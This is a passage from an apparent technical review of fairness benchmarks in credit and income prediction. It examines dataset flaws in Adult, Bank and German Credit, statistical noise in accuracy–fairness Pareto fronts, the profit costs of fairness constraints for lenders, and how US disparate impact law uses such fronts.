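Ding and colleagues also conclude that neither more data nor social progress necessarily reduces disparities, but this looks shakier. Their evidence is that the gap in true positive rates between white and Black people grew from 11.5 points in the rebuilt Adult data of 1994 to 14.8 points in the far larger ACS Income data of 2018. The $50,000 cut-off, however, bought much less in 2018, and about 37% of the ACS Income sample earned more than that, compared with 24% in 1994. Their own experiment shows that gaps change with the cut-off,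 so the comparison mixes the effect of time with the effect of a cut-off that was lower in real terms.

### One name for several datasets

Two papers that report results on "Bank" may differ in more than which version of the table they used. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, looked at how 142 papers used 36 datasets. In half of 262 prediction experiments, a reader would have to guess which columns went into the model or couldn't find out at all. The nine papers that used Bank did so in seven different ways, counting only differences in the version of the table, the sensitive attribute and the coding of that attribute.

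Simson and colleagues trained 13 ordinary models on each of the seven variants and ranked them separately by F1 and by equalized odds gap. The average correlation between variants' rankings was 0.75 for F1 and 0.04 for the equalized odds gap, where 1 means the order is identical and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. In one run, the model with the second-smallest gap on one variant had the second-largest on another.

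Some of this instability is expected. The variants define groups by age, marital status or job, and a model that treats age groups alike won't necessarily treat married and unmarried clients alike. Sampling error will also have changed the order of some closely ranked models. Still, there is almost no reason to expect the fairest model on one version of Bank to be the fairest on another.

The age cut-offs are especially arbitrary. The nine papers split age into two groups in three different ways. Separating clients aged 25 to 60 from everyone else leaves only 1,997 of 45,211 in the smaller group, by Le Quy and colleagues' count, and that group combines people in their early twenties with pensioners. If the young and the old differ from the middle group in opposite directions, the differences cancel and the measured gap shrinks, even though nobody's treatment has changed. On Adult, the same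 split puts 22.5% of people in the smaller group, and few of them, young or old, have a high income. The same code therefore makes a different age comparison on each dataset.

Sometimes two datasets share only a name. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026) reports results on a "Bank" dataset with 5,000 rows, using education and family as the sensitive attributes. The telemarketing tables have more than 40,000 rows and no column for family.

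Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes (2019), in *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems*, tested three routine preparation steps on Adult and German Credit: encoding categories, removing the sensitive attribute and resampling records. They found that changes to the training data affected fairness, particularly when one label was much more common than the other.

### What is wrong with German Credit

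German Credit is small and old, and the code table that UCI published with it was wrong in several places, as Fabris and colleagues explain, drawing on a 2019 investigation by Ulrike Grömping. The codes for foreign workers are reversed, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers at a bank in southern Germany appear to be German. This mistake doesn't change any accuracy or fairness gap, because a model treats the codes as arbitrary labels, but it undermines any attempt to explain what the model learned.

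The error in the column for sex and marital status is worse. One code covers both single men and women who are married, separated or divorced, although the original table assigned each code to a single sex. Cleaning the data can't recover the sex of anyone with this code, though the other codes do identify it. The 310 people whom Le Quy and colleagues count as women therefore include an unknown number of single men. Simson and colleagues examined 22 papers that used German Credit, and ten of them reported extracting sex or gender from the data.

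The age column is at least labelled accurately, but splitting it at 25 leaves only 190 people in the younger group. The share of bad loans is also artificial, because the sample includes extra bad loans added to balance the classes. If 5% of the bank's actual loans had gone bad, always predicting repayment would have been right 95% of the time instead of 70%, and the accuracy axis of every front on German Credit would look different.

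### How little accuracy there is to lose

On some of these datasets, even a good model is barely more accurate than a constant prediction. The table below adds two kinds of model to the constant baseline, including the logistic regression that Le Quy and colleagues trained. Its balanced accuracy is the average of its true positive rate and true negative rate (the share of negative cases it gets right), so a constant prediction always scores 50% on this measure.

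| Dataset | Constant prediction | Logistic regression | Its balanced accuracy | A strong model | Strong model's margin over constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 75.2% | 78.6% | 62.5% | 86.4% | 11 points |
| Default | 77.9% | 78.2% | 50.0% | about 82% | 4 points |
| Bank | 88.3% | 88.6% | 57.2% | about 91% | 3 points |
| German Credit | 70.0% | 69.7% | 57.1% | 74.8% | 5 points |

For Adult, the strong model is the gradient boosting model that Ding and colleagues trained on their rebuilt version of the dataset. For German Credit, it is the foundation model TabPFN, from *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025). TabPFN's accuracy has a reported spread of 4.6 points, nearly as large as the margin. The figures for Default and Bank are round numbers typical of well-tuned gradient boosting and don't come from a single experiment.

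Losing one point of accuracy erases about a tenth of the strong model's gain over a constant guess on Adult, a quarter on Default, and more than a third on Bank. A fairness method that loses one point on Bank therefore gives up about twice as large a share of that gain as one that loses two points on Adult, although a chart in percentage points would show the Bank loss as smaller.

Some results are therefore less reassuring than they look. Bechavod and Ligett often found almost no loss of accuracy, but their largest loss was on Adult, where the ordinary model had also been the most unfair. On Default, high accuracy after a fairness constraint means little unless the paper also shows that the model still finds defaulters.

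Accuracy can rank a model that detects no defaults above one that detects more than half of them. If 220 of 1,000 card customers will default, a model that flags nobody is 78% accurate, while a model that flags 300 people, 120 of them correctly, is 72% accurate. Balanced accuracy reverses the ranking, with 50% for the first model and about 66% for the second.

| Model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
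|---|---|---|
| Flags nobody | 78% | 50% |
| Flags 300 people | 72% | 66% |

On a front that plots accuracy, the model that flags nobody dominates the model that flags some defaulters, since it is more accurate and has no gap between groups. If the front plots balanced accuracy instead, the model that flags nobody becomes the worst acceptable option. A bank that wants to find defaulters would surely prefer the model that flags some of them.

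Balanced accuracy also builds in an assumption about how bad each error is. On these 1,000 customers, it counts a missed defaulter about 3.5 times as heavily as a wrongly flagged payer, because payers outnumber defaulters by that ratio. On German Credit the ratio would be 2.3, while the bank's own cost matrix uses five. A lender that knows its costs should plot those instead.

AUC measures how well a score ranks people. A constant score has an AUC of 0.5 whatever the base rate, which makes datasets easier to compare, but AUC does not depend on where the cut-offs are. In the worked example with two groups of 100 loan applicants, the scores have an AUC of 0.84 under all four policies, including the most accurate one and both versions of parity. AUC is useful for choosing a score before setting thresholds, but a front drawn with it would hide any accuracy lost by using thresholds to reach parity.

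### What happens to a person with a positive prediction

The fairness axis has a similar problem of meaning, because the predictions lead to very different things.

| Dataset | Positive prediction | Likely consequence for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Earns more than $50,000 | None |
| Bank | Will open a term deposit | A sales call |
| Default | Will miss next month's payment | A warning or a lower credit limit |
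| German Credit | Will repay | A loan |

Nobody uses predictions from the Adult dataset to grant or refuse anything. Parity on Adult means labelling the same share of women and men as high earners, which doesn't raise any woman's pay. Fabris and colleagues call the task contrived and doubt that it has much social use. No income cut-off is the right one either, because there is no decision to match it to.

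In the Bank dataset, parity equalises how often the bank calls married and unmarried clients. A call might be a useful offer or a nuisance, so it isn't clear which group a gap harms. Levelling down would do real harm in lending, but here it means that some people get fewer sales calls.

Many models trained on the Bank dataset can't be used to decide whom to call, because one of their inputs is the length of the call, which the bank knows only once the call is over. Call length is also a strong predictor of the outcome. Le Quy and colleagues show that 98.5% of clients who talked for less than two minutes declined, while 48.4% of those who talked for more than ten minutes subscribed. A front drawn with this column therefore starts from an accuracy that the bank couldn't reach when planning a campaign.

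Only the two credit datasets come close to representing a loan decision. Default covers existing card customers, not applicants. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) reasonably uses it to model a bank auditing an internal prediction tool. The paper also notes that the data came from a large Taiwanese bank after a wave of defaults, so the 22% default rate may reflect conditions in Taiwan in 2005 more than the behavior of card customers elsewhere. German Credit is closer to a real lending decision, but its borrowers took out their loans half a century ago.

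### Replacements, and a test of transfer

Researchers have started to use other datasets. *fairret* (2023) drops Adult and German Credit because of their contrived tasks, noise and coding mistakes, and tests instead on ACS Income, Default, Bank and a set of law school records. Simson and colleagues checked papers from 2023 and found most of the old habits unchanged, though many researchers had quickly adopted the new census tasks.

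These tasks are large and carefully documented, and the law requires people to answer the survey. Ding and colleagues also report the constant baseline for each task, which makes the margins easy to see.

| Task (2018, whole US) | Constant prediction | Gradient boosting | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 63.1% | 79.7% | 16.6 points |
| Public health insurance | 70.2% | 78.5% | 8.3 points |
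| Same address as a year ago | 73.6% | 75.7% | 2.1 points |
| Employment | 56.7% | 78.5% | 21.8 points |
| Commute over 20 minutes | 56.3% | 65.0% | 8.7 points |

The address task has a smaller margin over its baseline than Bank, so a new dataset doesn't guarantee a meaningful accuracy axis. The baselines for the five tasks average 64%, and the best foundation model that Kenfack and colleagues tested averaged 77.1% on versions of these tasks in eight states. FairTFM at its strongest setting reached 68.8%, about eight points lower. If those states resemble the country, that loss is roughly three fifths of the best model's margin over the baselines.

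The census tasks still use only American data, and none of them involves a credit decision. Researchers can use them to test whether one algorithm outperforms another, which is all Ding and colleagues designed them for.

In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) assembled a broad collection of 44 datasets called FairGround, with standard code for preparing each one. Nearly 60% of the datasets come from the US. They paired each dataset with its sensitive attributes to get 136 cases, then ran seven fairness methods and an ordinary logistic regression five times on each case. Many of the methods changed accuracy and fairness by no more than one point. When the changes were larger, gains in fairness often came with losses in performance, so the trade-off is not limited to Adult. The ranking of the methods varied a great deal from case to case, and no method was consistently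 best.

They also looked for features of a dataset that predict how much a method will change the equalized odds gap. How well the other columns reveal the sensitive attribute mattered for every method, while the difference in base rates was critical for some and negligible for others. If that holds up, a lender could look for benchmark datasets that resemble its own records in these respects, instead of using the most popular one.

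Testing whether a particular front transfers requires drawing it on one population and measuring the same models on another, which studies that analyse many datasets one at a time don't do. The experiments across states and years did this for the two ends of a front, the unconstrained model and exact parity, and found that parity lasted over time but often failed across state lines. A lender could test the whole curve by training 20 models along it on one year's applicants, plotting them again on the next year's, and counting how many have become dominated. If few have, the lender can still use the old curve to choose a compromise between accuracy and fairness. If most have, it should pay more attention to how often it redraws the curve than to which algorithm it uses.

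## How much of a measured trade-off is noise or tuning

A test set is only a sample, and another sample from the same population would give slightly different accuracies and fairness gaps. A lender that took 20 models from a Pareto front and plotted them again on next year's applicants would find some of them dominated, even if the applicant population hadn't changed. Retraining the models with a new random seed or a different learning rate would also move them on the plot. A front can reliably show an accuracy loss of one or two percentage points only if these movements are much smaller than the loss.

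### The standard error of one point

An accuracy a measured on n people has a standard error of

√( a(1 − a) / n ),

which is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the accuracy on an unlimited number of similar people. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side.

| Test set | People | Accuracy | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 13,567 | 85% | 0.3 points | 84.4% to 85.6% |
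| German Credit | 300 | 75% | 2.5 points | 70.1% to 79.9% |

Both test sets are 30% of their dataset. *FairRF* (d'Alosio and Moussa, 2026) split the two datasets in this proportion 20 times, so its results can be used to check the formula. Across the splits, the accuracy of an ordinary logistic regression had a standard deviation of 0.3 points on Adult and 2.2 points on German Credit.

Comparing two models on the same people gives a smaller error, because most people get the same decision from both models and add nothing to the difference. Let b be the share of people for whom only the first model is right, and c the share for whom only the second is. The difference in accuracy is b − c, with a standard error of

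√( (b + c − (b − c)²) / n ).

Liu and Vicente measured a 1.5-point loss of accuracy from moving to parity on Adult. If the move changes the decisions for 5% of the test set, the standard error of that loss is 0.19 points, compared with 0.43 if each model had its own test set. The loss is about eight standard errors, so sampling error can't explain it. On German Credit, if the decisions change for 10% of the test set, the standard error is 1.8 points. A loss of 2 points there means six more mistakes among 300 people, which could easily be chance.

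### Why gaps are noisier

A demographic parity gap compares two selection rates, s(a) and s(b), measured on groups of n(a) and n(b) people. Its standard error is

√( s(a)(1 − s(a)) / n(a) + s(b)(1 − s(b)) / n(b) ),

and the smaller group usually contributes most of it. The equal opportunity gap has the same formula, but it counts only people whose true outcome is positive. The next table applies it to the same two test sets, with plausible rates for each group.

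| Gap | Smaller group | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, demographic parity by sex | about 4,400 women | 0.6 points |
| Adult, equal opportunity by sex | about 480 women with high incomes | 2.5 points |
| German Credit, demographic parity by age | 57 borrowers aged 25 or younger | 7 points |
| German Credit, equal opportunity by age | 33 of those borrowers, who repaid | 8 points |

Even on Adult, then, an equal opportunity gap of 4 points is compatible with no gap at all.

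Noise also makes fair models look unfair, because a gap is an absolute value and errors in either direction raise it above zero. If a model's true selection rate is 70% in both age groups, its measured gap on the German Credit test set will average 5.4 percentage points.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, prove that the measured difference in selection rates follows a bell curve when the groups are large. When any combination of group and decision contains fewer than 30 people, they instead simulate many pairs of selection rates that fit the counts and use them to calculate an interval for the difference. Some groups are too small for either method to detect a disparity. If a model refuses 90% of all applicants, a test at the 5% level cannot establish that it disadvantages a group with fewer than 35 members, even if it refuses all of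 them. The Bank dataset is close to this case because only 12% of its clients subscribed.

### Half the disparity for 2% of accuracy

A 2026 result looks very different with these errors in mind. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* links each person to similar people, or to an average of their group, and smooths the data along these links before classification. It reports that on German Credit, giving up about 2% of accuracy cuts the demographic parity gap by nearly 50%. It reports similar figures for Adult, but on COMPAS, halving the gap lowers accuracy by nearly a third.

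The paper also selects one model of each type by weighting accuracy, parity and consistency equally. The table below shows four of these models, with gaps in percentage points.

| Model | German Credit, accuracy | German Credit, gap by age | Adult, accuracy | Adult, gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 79.3% | 26.3 | 80.5% | 6.6 |
| Links to nearest neighbours | 77.6% | 13.1 | 80.9% | 14.1 |
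| Links to everyone within a set distance | 77.9% | 20.6 | 73.8% | 1.9 |
| Links to group averages | 76.6% | 15.4 | 73.4% | 1.7 |

On German Credit, the nearest-neighbour model halves the gap and loses 1.7 points of accuracy. The published accuracies are consistent with a test set of 250 loans. Since 15% of the borrowers count as young, about 37 of them would be in that set. The lost accuracy would then be about four more misclassified loans. If the whole change in the gap came from the younger group, it would mean different decisions for five people. Even if all five decisions changed in the same direction, a rough 95% interval for the reduction in the gap would run from 2 to 24 points. The paper's own error figures are smaller, but they come from four versions of each model scored on one test set, so they leave out the variation due to which loans were in that set.

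Adult is large enough that a 2% loss is unlikely to be just noise, but the models selected there don't support the headline claim. The nearest-neighbour model has twice the gap of logistic regression, and the two models with small gaps are less accurate than predicting a low income for everyone, which is 75% accurate. The front may contain a better compromise that the equal weighting did not select. The paper's summary table is labelled as an average over all datasets but repeats the German Credit differences exactly, so the paper's general conclusions about which model is best rest largely on the smallest dataset. The COMPAS result is also doubtful, because logistic regression is 95.5% accurate there, compared with 67% in the tests by d'Alosio and Moussa. One of the input columns probably revealed the outcome.

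### Choosing the front on the test set

Keeping only the non-dominated models on a front adds a further error, because it favors models that scored well by luck. Suppose that 20 models all have a true accuracy of 75% on German Credit, and that any two of them give different predictions for 30 of the 300 people in the test set. The best of the 20 will score about 77.4% on average. The fairness axis has the same problem. If the 20 models were all perfectly fair and their errors were independent, the smallest measured fairness gap would average 0.4 points, although a typical one would be above 5.

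Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mind the Gap* that picking non-dominated models by their test scores makes the front look better than anything a user could obtain, because a user has to choose a model before seeing those scores. Picking models this way also lets a method improve its result just by returning more models to pick from.

Their remedy is to choose the models on a separate validation set and then measure only those on the test set, where some will be dominated by others. The optimistic front drops the dominated models. The pessimistic front keeps only the models that dominate none of the others, which is what an unlucky user would get. If the two fronts are far apart, the choice made on the validation set was unreliable.

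They tried this on German Credit, with 200 loans for validation and 200 for testing. The objectives were precision and recall, not fairness, but the selection problem is the same. The table gives hypervolumes for a random forest as they tested more settings.

| Settings tried | Validation front | Optimistic test front | Pessimistic test front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.583 | 0.565 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.627 | 0.606 |
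| 500 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.572 |

Increasing the search from 200 settings to 500 improved the validation front but made the pessimistic test front worse. After 500 settings, the optimistic and pessimistic test fronts differed by 10% of the optimistic hypervolume. After 200 settings, the random forest's pessimistic front scored higher than a linear model's optimistic one, but after 500 the two models' ranges overlapped.

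*Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) proves that a front computed on a large enough sample has a point near every truly optimal trade-off. Even then, some other points on the front may be close to optimal on one objective, such as accuracy, and not on another.

### An interval for the curve

A lender wants a front to show the smallest fairness gap achievable at a given accuracy, but an interval for one model gives little information about that. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, construct intervals for this smallest gap. They train a single YOTO network and measure it at many fairness weights on calibration data not used in training.

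Suppose that at one weight the network has an accuracy between 83% and 85% and a gap between 4 and 8 points. The best possible model with at least 83% accuracy must then have a gap of 8 points or less, because the network achieves that. If the 83% and 8-point bounds each hold with 97.5% confidence, the conclusion holds with 95% confidence. This upper limit is still valid if the network is badly trained, but it is then further above the smallest possible gap.

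The lower limit is harder to set, because a better model might exist. At 85% accuracy, the smallest possible gap is at least 4 − Δ, where Δ is how much the network's gap exceeds the smallest gap possible at the same accuracy. Δ is unknown, so Taufiq and colleagues estimate it by training two ordinary models. If either beats the network, they move the lower limit down until it lies below both. They also prove that, under standard assumptions, Δ shrinks as the training data grow.

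The intervals can be wide. The simplest formula they use for accuracy is

± √( ln(2/α) / (2n) ),

where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With a tenth of the data set aside for calibration, this gives about 2 points either way on Adult and 14 on German Credit. Approximate methods give narrower intervals. The guarantee also applies to each point separately, so across 20 points on a curve, one would expect about one miss.

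In one demonstration on COMPAS, the same network produced different trade-off curves on two test samples. One curve looked worse at accuracies between 62% and 66%, and a reader could easily have mistaken that gap for a difference between two methods.

They then checked other methods against these intervals on Adult, COMPAS, a set of face photographs and a set of online comments, using all three fairness gaps. Each experiment used 40 models from every method except YOTO.

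| Method | Results inside the intervals | Results worse than the intervals allow |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 51% | 45% |
| Post-processing with a randomised threshold method | 65% | 35% |
| Penalty with a log-sigmoid surrogate | 66% | 33% |
| Reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues | 79% | 21% |
| Penalty with a linear surrogate | 85% | 14% |
| Penalty with a kernel density estimate | 97% | 3% |
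| Separately trained networks | 98% | 2% |

More than half of each method's results were inside the intervals, so many apparent differences between methods could be sampling error. But sampling error can't explain the worst adversarial results. The post-processing figure is some evidence against the view that group thresholds are enough, although the method isn't the exact threshold search that Cruz and Hardt used.

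In this study, YOTO matched the separately trained networks in about a fortieth of the computing time. But in Sakata and Fukuchi's comparison, it had the lowest hypervolume of five methods on Adult. The two studies used different implementations and tuned them differently, which may affect the results as much as the choice of method does.

### Seeds and training settings

Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, tested how much such choices affect the ranking of fairness methods. An earlier benchmark had compared many methods under one standard set of training settings and ranked HSIC first. HSIC penalises statistical dependence between a model's predictions and the sensitive attribute. Ganesh and colleagues reran seven methods on seven datasets, including Adult, Bank and German Credit. They used seven combinations of batch size, learning rate and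 network shape, three strengths of each fairness penalty, and several random seeds.

On Adult, HSIC did best under the original settings. Under other settings, Prejudice Remover and a direct penalty on the demographic parity gap (DiffDP) did as well or better. With very large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well failed to converge, while two adversarial methods that had looked mediocre scored well on fairness. HSIC also lost its lead on German Credit and COMPAS. HSIC estimates dependence by comparing people within a batch, and training on these small datasets used small batches.

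When Ganesh and colleagues kept only each method's best runs across all settings, several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, and all seven were competitive on German Credit. They conclude that the choice of settings can make a method look better than the others. Another possible explanation for the German Credit result is that the dataset is too small to separate seven methods even if they differ.

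Models plotted at almost the same point can also give different predictions for the same person. Ganesh and colleagues took models of similar accuracy and counted the people whose prediction changed with the model.

| Dataset | No fairness method | DiffDP | HSIC | Adversarial debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 17% | 30% | 28% | 47% |
| Bank | 15% | 16% | 17% | 26% |
| German Credit | 55% | 57% | 55% | 87% |

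On Adult, adversarial debiasing makes the predictions for nearly half of the people depend on choices such as the random seed. A Pareto front doesn't show this, and a refused applicant might reasonably care about it more than about the lender's position on the front.

Tuning seems to matter less for some methods than for neural networks. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tried several settings for two versions of the reductions method on Adult, COMPAS and ACS Income, with boosted trees as the underlying model, and the results differed only modestly from those with the default settings. The study held the fairness limits fixed and trained on synthetic data designed to protect privacy, so it doesn't contradict the results for neural networks.

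Post-processing results can also depend on the random seed. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) found that Fairlearn's threshold tool gave different outputs in otherwise identical runs. The study had fixed its classifiers' seeds but not the separate seed the tool uses to choose between thresholds at random.

### Rankings that depend on the fairness measure

*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of weighting training records: equal weights, weights from the standard reweighing formula, and weights that an evolutionary search adjusts for accuracy and fairness together. It uses random forests on 11 datasets, including German Credit but not Adult. For every combination of dataset, weighting and objectives, it evaluates 1,000 models on each of 20 splits. The table counts the datasets on which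 the evolved weights gave a significantly higher hypervolume than both alternatives.

| Performance measure | Demographic parity | Gap in false negative rates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| AUC | 7 of 11 | 5 of 11 |

A paper that reported only accuracy and demographic parity would have found one method best in nearly every comparison. The design also favours the evolved weights, because their 1,000 models use different weights and so spread along the front, while the 1,000 models for each alternative differ only in their random seed. Saini and colleagues then built every front from test-set scores, which favours whichever method produces the most varied models. The smallest dataset has only 303 records.

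The best method also depended on the fairness measure in d'Alosio and Moussa's tests. FairRF searches for random forest settings, flips the sensitive attribute in some training records, and returns a Pareto front. They compared it with 26 baselines on five datasets, including Adult, Bank and German Credit. For the comparison with established fairness methods, they counted how often each method appeared on the pooled Pareto front. Reweighing with logistic regression appeared most often for demographic parity, and a post-processing method with random forests appeared most often for the average gap in true and false positive rates. No method clearly led for equal opportunity.

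Some of FairRF's gains are much larger than the noise. On Adult, with race as the sensitive attribute, its accuracy was 85.5% and its gap 7.3 points, compared with 84.1% and 10.2 points for an ordinary random forest. The standard deviations across splits were at most 0.6 points. On German Credit, with age as the attribute, the gap fell from 12.8 points to 5.8, which is about the average gap that a perfectly fair model would show by chance on so few people.

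These figures are averages over all the models on each FairRF front, so they may not describe any model a lender could use. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the search scored its candidates on the validation data or the test set. If it used the test set, the comparison is biased in FairRF's favor.

### What a credible front must report

Much of this uncertainty is avoidable, or at least easy to disclose. A reader needs five things to judge a front:

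1. The number of people in each group of the test set, and how many of them have each true outcome. These counts are enough to estimate the error of every gap.
2. The number of models trained and the data used to choose among them. The chart should include every model chosen on the validation set, even those that turn out to be dominated on the test set.
3. Intervals for both axes, and a paired interval for the accuracy lost relative to the unconstrained model.
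4. Results over several splits and several seeds, kept apart. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) used 100 splits of Adult and COMPAS with three seeds on each. It acknowledges that runs sharing a split aren't independent, and it checked that the ranking survived averaging the seeds within each split.
5. The tuning budget of each method, and which datasets and measures the researchers settled on in advance. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) fixed its list of 21 datasets before training any fairness method, gave the methods comparable budgets and ran everything with 11 seeds.

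Averaging over many tasks also reduces noise, but by less than it would if the tasks were independent. The 120 census tasks in Kenfack and colleagues' study all come from one survey, and many differ only in the sensitive attribute.

Reporting standards can't make up for a test set that is too small. If a parity constraint changes the decisions for 5% of people, detecting a one-point loss of accuracy with 80% probability requires a test set of about 3,900 people. Adult, Default and Bank are large enough to provide one, but German Credit isn't.

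## What fairness constraints cost lenders and do for borrowers

Accuracy gives equal weight to rejecting an applicant who would have repaid and approving one who defaults. The lender loses the interest in the first case and perhaps most of the loan in the second, so even a precise estimate of lost accuracy can't be converted into money. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, plotted Pareto fronts using profit instead of accuracy.

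### Profit on seven credit datasets

They used seven datasets, including German Credit and a version of Default, and compared applicants under 25 with everyone else. They assumed a lender earns 26.64% of the loan if the customer repays. If the customer defaults, the lender has a 55% chance of losing nothing, a 10% chance of losing the whole loan, and a 35% chance of losing some amount in between, so the average loss after a default is 27.5% of the loan.

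With these figures, a lender breaks even on an applicant who has about a 51% chance of repaying. In the worked example with two groups of 100 applicants, it would accept the top two bins in both groups, as would the lender that cares only about accuracy. Approving group B's 0.4 bin to reach demographic parity would then lower its profit by 13%. The cautious lender, which loses five times as much on a default as it earns on a repayment, gave up at least half its profit to reach parity with the same applicants. The cost of parity therefore depends heavily on the lender's margins, which none of the accuracy fronts include.

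The profit formula as printed also subtracts the lost interest whenever the lender refuses someone who would have repaid. That interest is already missing from the lender's income, so the formula counts the loss twice. A lender following the formula would approve anyone with more than a 34% chance of repaying.

Kozodoi and colleagues compared eight fairness methods with ordinary models. The table gives the average change on test data across the seven datasets. The last column shows their version of the equalized odds gap.

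| Method | Profit | Demographic parity gap | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | −23.0% | −66.0% | −61.2% |
| Disparate impact remover, which alters the data | −10.6% | −5.3% | −4.5% |
| Prejudice remover, a penalty during training | −4.3% | −11.5% | −9.4% |
| Adversarial debiasing | −13.9% | −9.4% | −3.0% |
| Meta fair algorithm, a constraint during training | −7.3% | +7.5% | +20.9% |
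| Reject option classification | −30.7% | −74.8% | −74.6% |
| Equalized odds thresholds of Hardt and colleagues | −59.7% | −25.8% | +11.1% |
| Platt scaling, which recalibrates scores by group | −27.0% | +85.3% | +108.5% |

The post-processing results are only weak evidence against the view that group thresholds on one accurate score are enough. The method tested, reject option classification, approves young applicants and refuses older ones whenever the score falls in a band around one half. This lowers the young group's cut-off and raises the older group's by the same amount. When 11% of applicants are young, as in one of the datasets, the threshold formula that Sakata and Fukuchi use would move the young group's cut-off about eight times as far as the older group's. Equal shifts refuse many older applicants for very little gain in parity.

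On German Credit, the equalized odds thresholds had a different problem, which was too little data. Kozodoi and colleagues fitted each post-processing method on a fifth of the training data, or 120 loans for this dataset. About 23 of those went to young borrowers, far too few to estimate two error rates.

They recommend separation as the best fairness measure for lenders, and score it as

½ × | (FPR(a) − FPR(b)) + (TPR(a) − TPR(b)) |.

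Across models, the separation score had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the demographic parity gap, and they conclude that a lender needs only one of the two. Much of the agreement comes from the formulas, because a group's selection rate is a weighted average of its true and false positive rates, and the separation score compares the plain averages of the same two rates. Differences in the two rates can also cancel in the separation score. If a model's approval rate is 10 points lower for young people than for older people among those who would repay, and 10 points higher among those who would default, it predicts worse for the young in both respects, yet its separation score is zero, the best possible.

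On the fronts of profit against separation, lowering the separation score below 0.2 reduced profit by an average of 4.91% compared with the most profitable model, and reaching zero reduced it by more than 35%. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that lenders can cut discrimination to a reasonable level at fairly low cost. But 0.2 is a lenient target, since the most accurate policy in the worked example scores 0.204 before any correction. The researchers also chose the points on each front by test results, which understates how much profit fairness would cost lenders on new applicants.

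The 35% figure, however, is too high. Approving everyone always gives a gap of zero, and the profit from doing so can be calculated from the default rate. The last column below compares that profit with the profit of a perfect model, which approves exactly the people who will repay. No real model can earn more than the perfect one, so the column shows the most profit a lender could lose by requiring a zero gap.

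| Dataset | Applicants | Under 25 | Default rate | Greatest possible cost of a zero gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 19% | 30% | 44% |
| Benelux lender | 3,123 | 12% | 33% | 51% |
| Default | 23,531 | 14% | 23% | 31% |
| UK lender | 30,000 | 20% | 4% | 4% |
| PAKDD competition | 50,000 | 11% | 26% | 36% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 2% | 7% | 8% |
| Home Credit | 307,511 | 4% | 8% | 9% |

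The last column averages 26%. If exact equality cost more than 35% in the experiments, the methods missed a better policy that requires no model. Nobody should recommend that policy, since it gives a loan to every future defaulter, but it shows that the steep end of these fronts reflects the methods tested rather than the true cost of equality.

### Who gains from a more accurate model

A lender can also change its approval gap without any fairness constraint, by adopting a better model. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted default on US mortgages with traditional statistical models and with machine learning. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than other borrowers to gain from the switch to machine learning.

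A small example shows how this can happen without any error in the data. Suppose that an old model gives everyone in two groups of 100 a 60% chance of repaying, and that this is correct on average in each group. A better model splits the groups further:

| | Higher score | Lower score | Average | People who gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 people at 65% | 20 people at 40% | 60% | 80 |
| Group B | 50 people at 80% | 50 people at 40% | 60% | 50 |

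With a cut-off of one half, the old model approved everybody. The new one approves 80% of A and 50% of B, so the more accurate model has created a 30-point gap in approval rates between groups with the same base rate.

Fuster and colleagues distinguish two ways better technology can have such effects. A flexible model may find real patterns that a simpler one misses, for example that a large debt matters more at a low income. Or it may combine permitted columns to infer a characteristic the lender left out, such as race, which they call triangulation. Removing columns that reveal race would reduce triangulation, but not the effects that arise when a flexible model correctly finds more variation in risk within one group.

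This result is compatible with Albanesi and Vamossy's finding that machine learning predicts default more accurately for minority borrowers, because a more accurate prediction can be less favourable to the borrower.

### The front as evidence of discrimination

US law gives the Pareto front a use that has nothing to do with choosing a preferred compromise. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a lender can be liable for a neutral-looking policy that disadvantages a protected group, even without any intent to discriminate. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, describe how a case proceeds:

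1. The applicant shows that the policy produces a disparity, such as a lower approval rate for women.
2. The lender shows that the policy meets a legitimate business need, such as predicting default.
3. The applicant can still win by presenting a less discriminatory alternative, a policy that serves the same need with less disparity.

Read most strictly, the third step requires a model that dominates the lender's own. No such model exists if the lender is already on the front, so the lender is safe from a challenge at this step. A lender below the front could have treated one group better without a loss elsewhere. Laufer and colleagues point out that dominating models may be common, because many equally accurate models can make different predictions about the same people.

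A looser reading also exposes lenders on the Pareto front, because it allows alternatives that are slightly worse for business. US agencies have never settled on one wording, and *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) collects several. The Department of Housing and Urban Development refused to require that an alternative be "equally effective", and the federal regulator of housing finance suggested that lenders may sometimes have to bear minimal costs. Joint guidance by the credit regulators has used both "equally effective" and "approximately equally effective". When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) acted against the car lenders Honda and Toyota over interest added by dealers, every alternative policy it named would have cost them some revenue.

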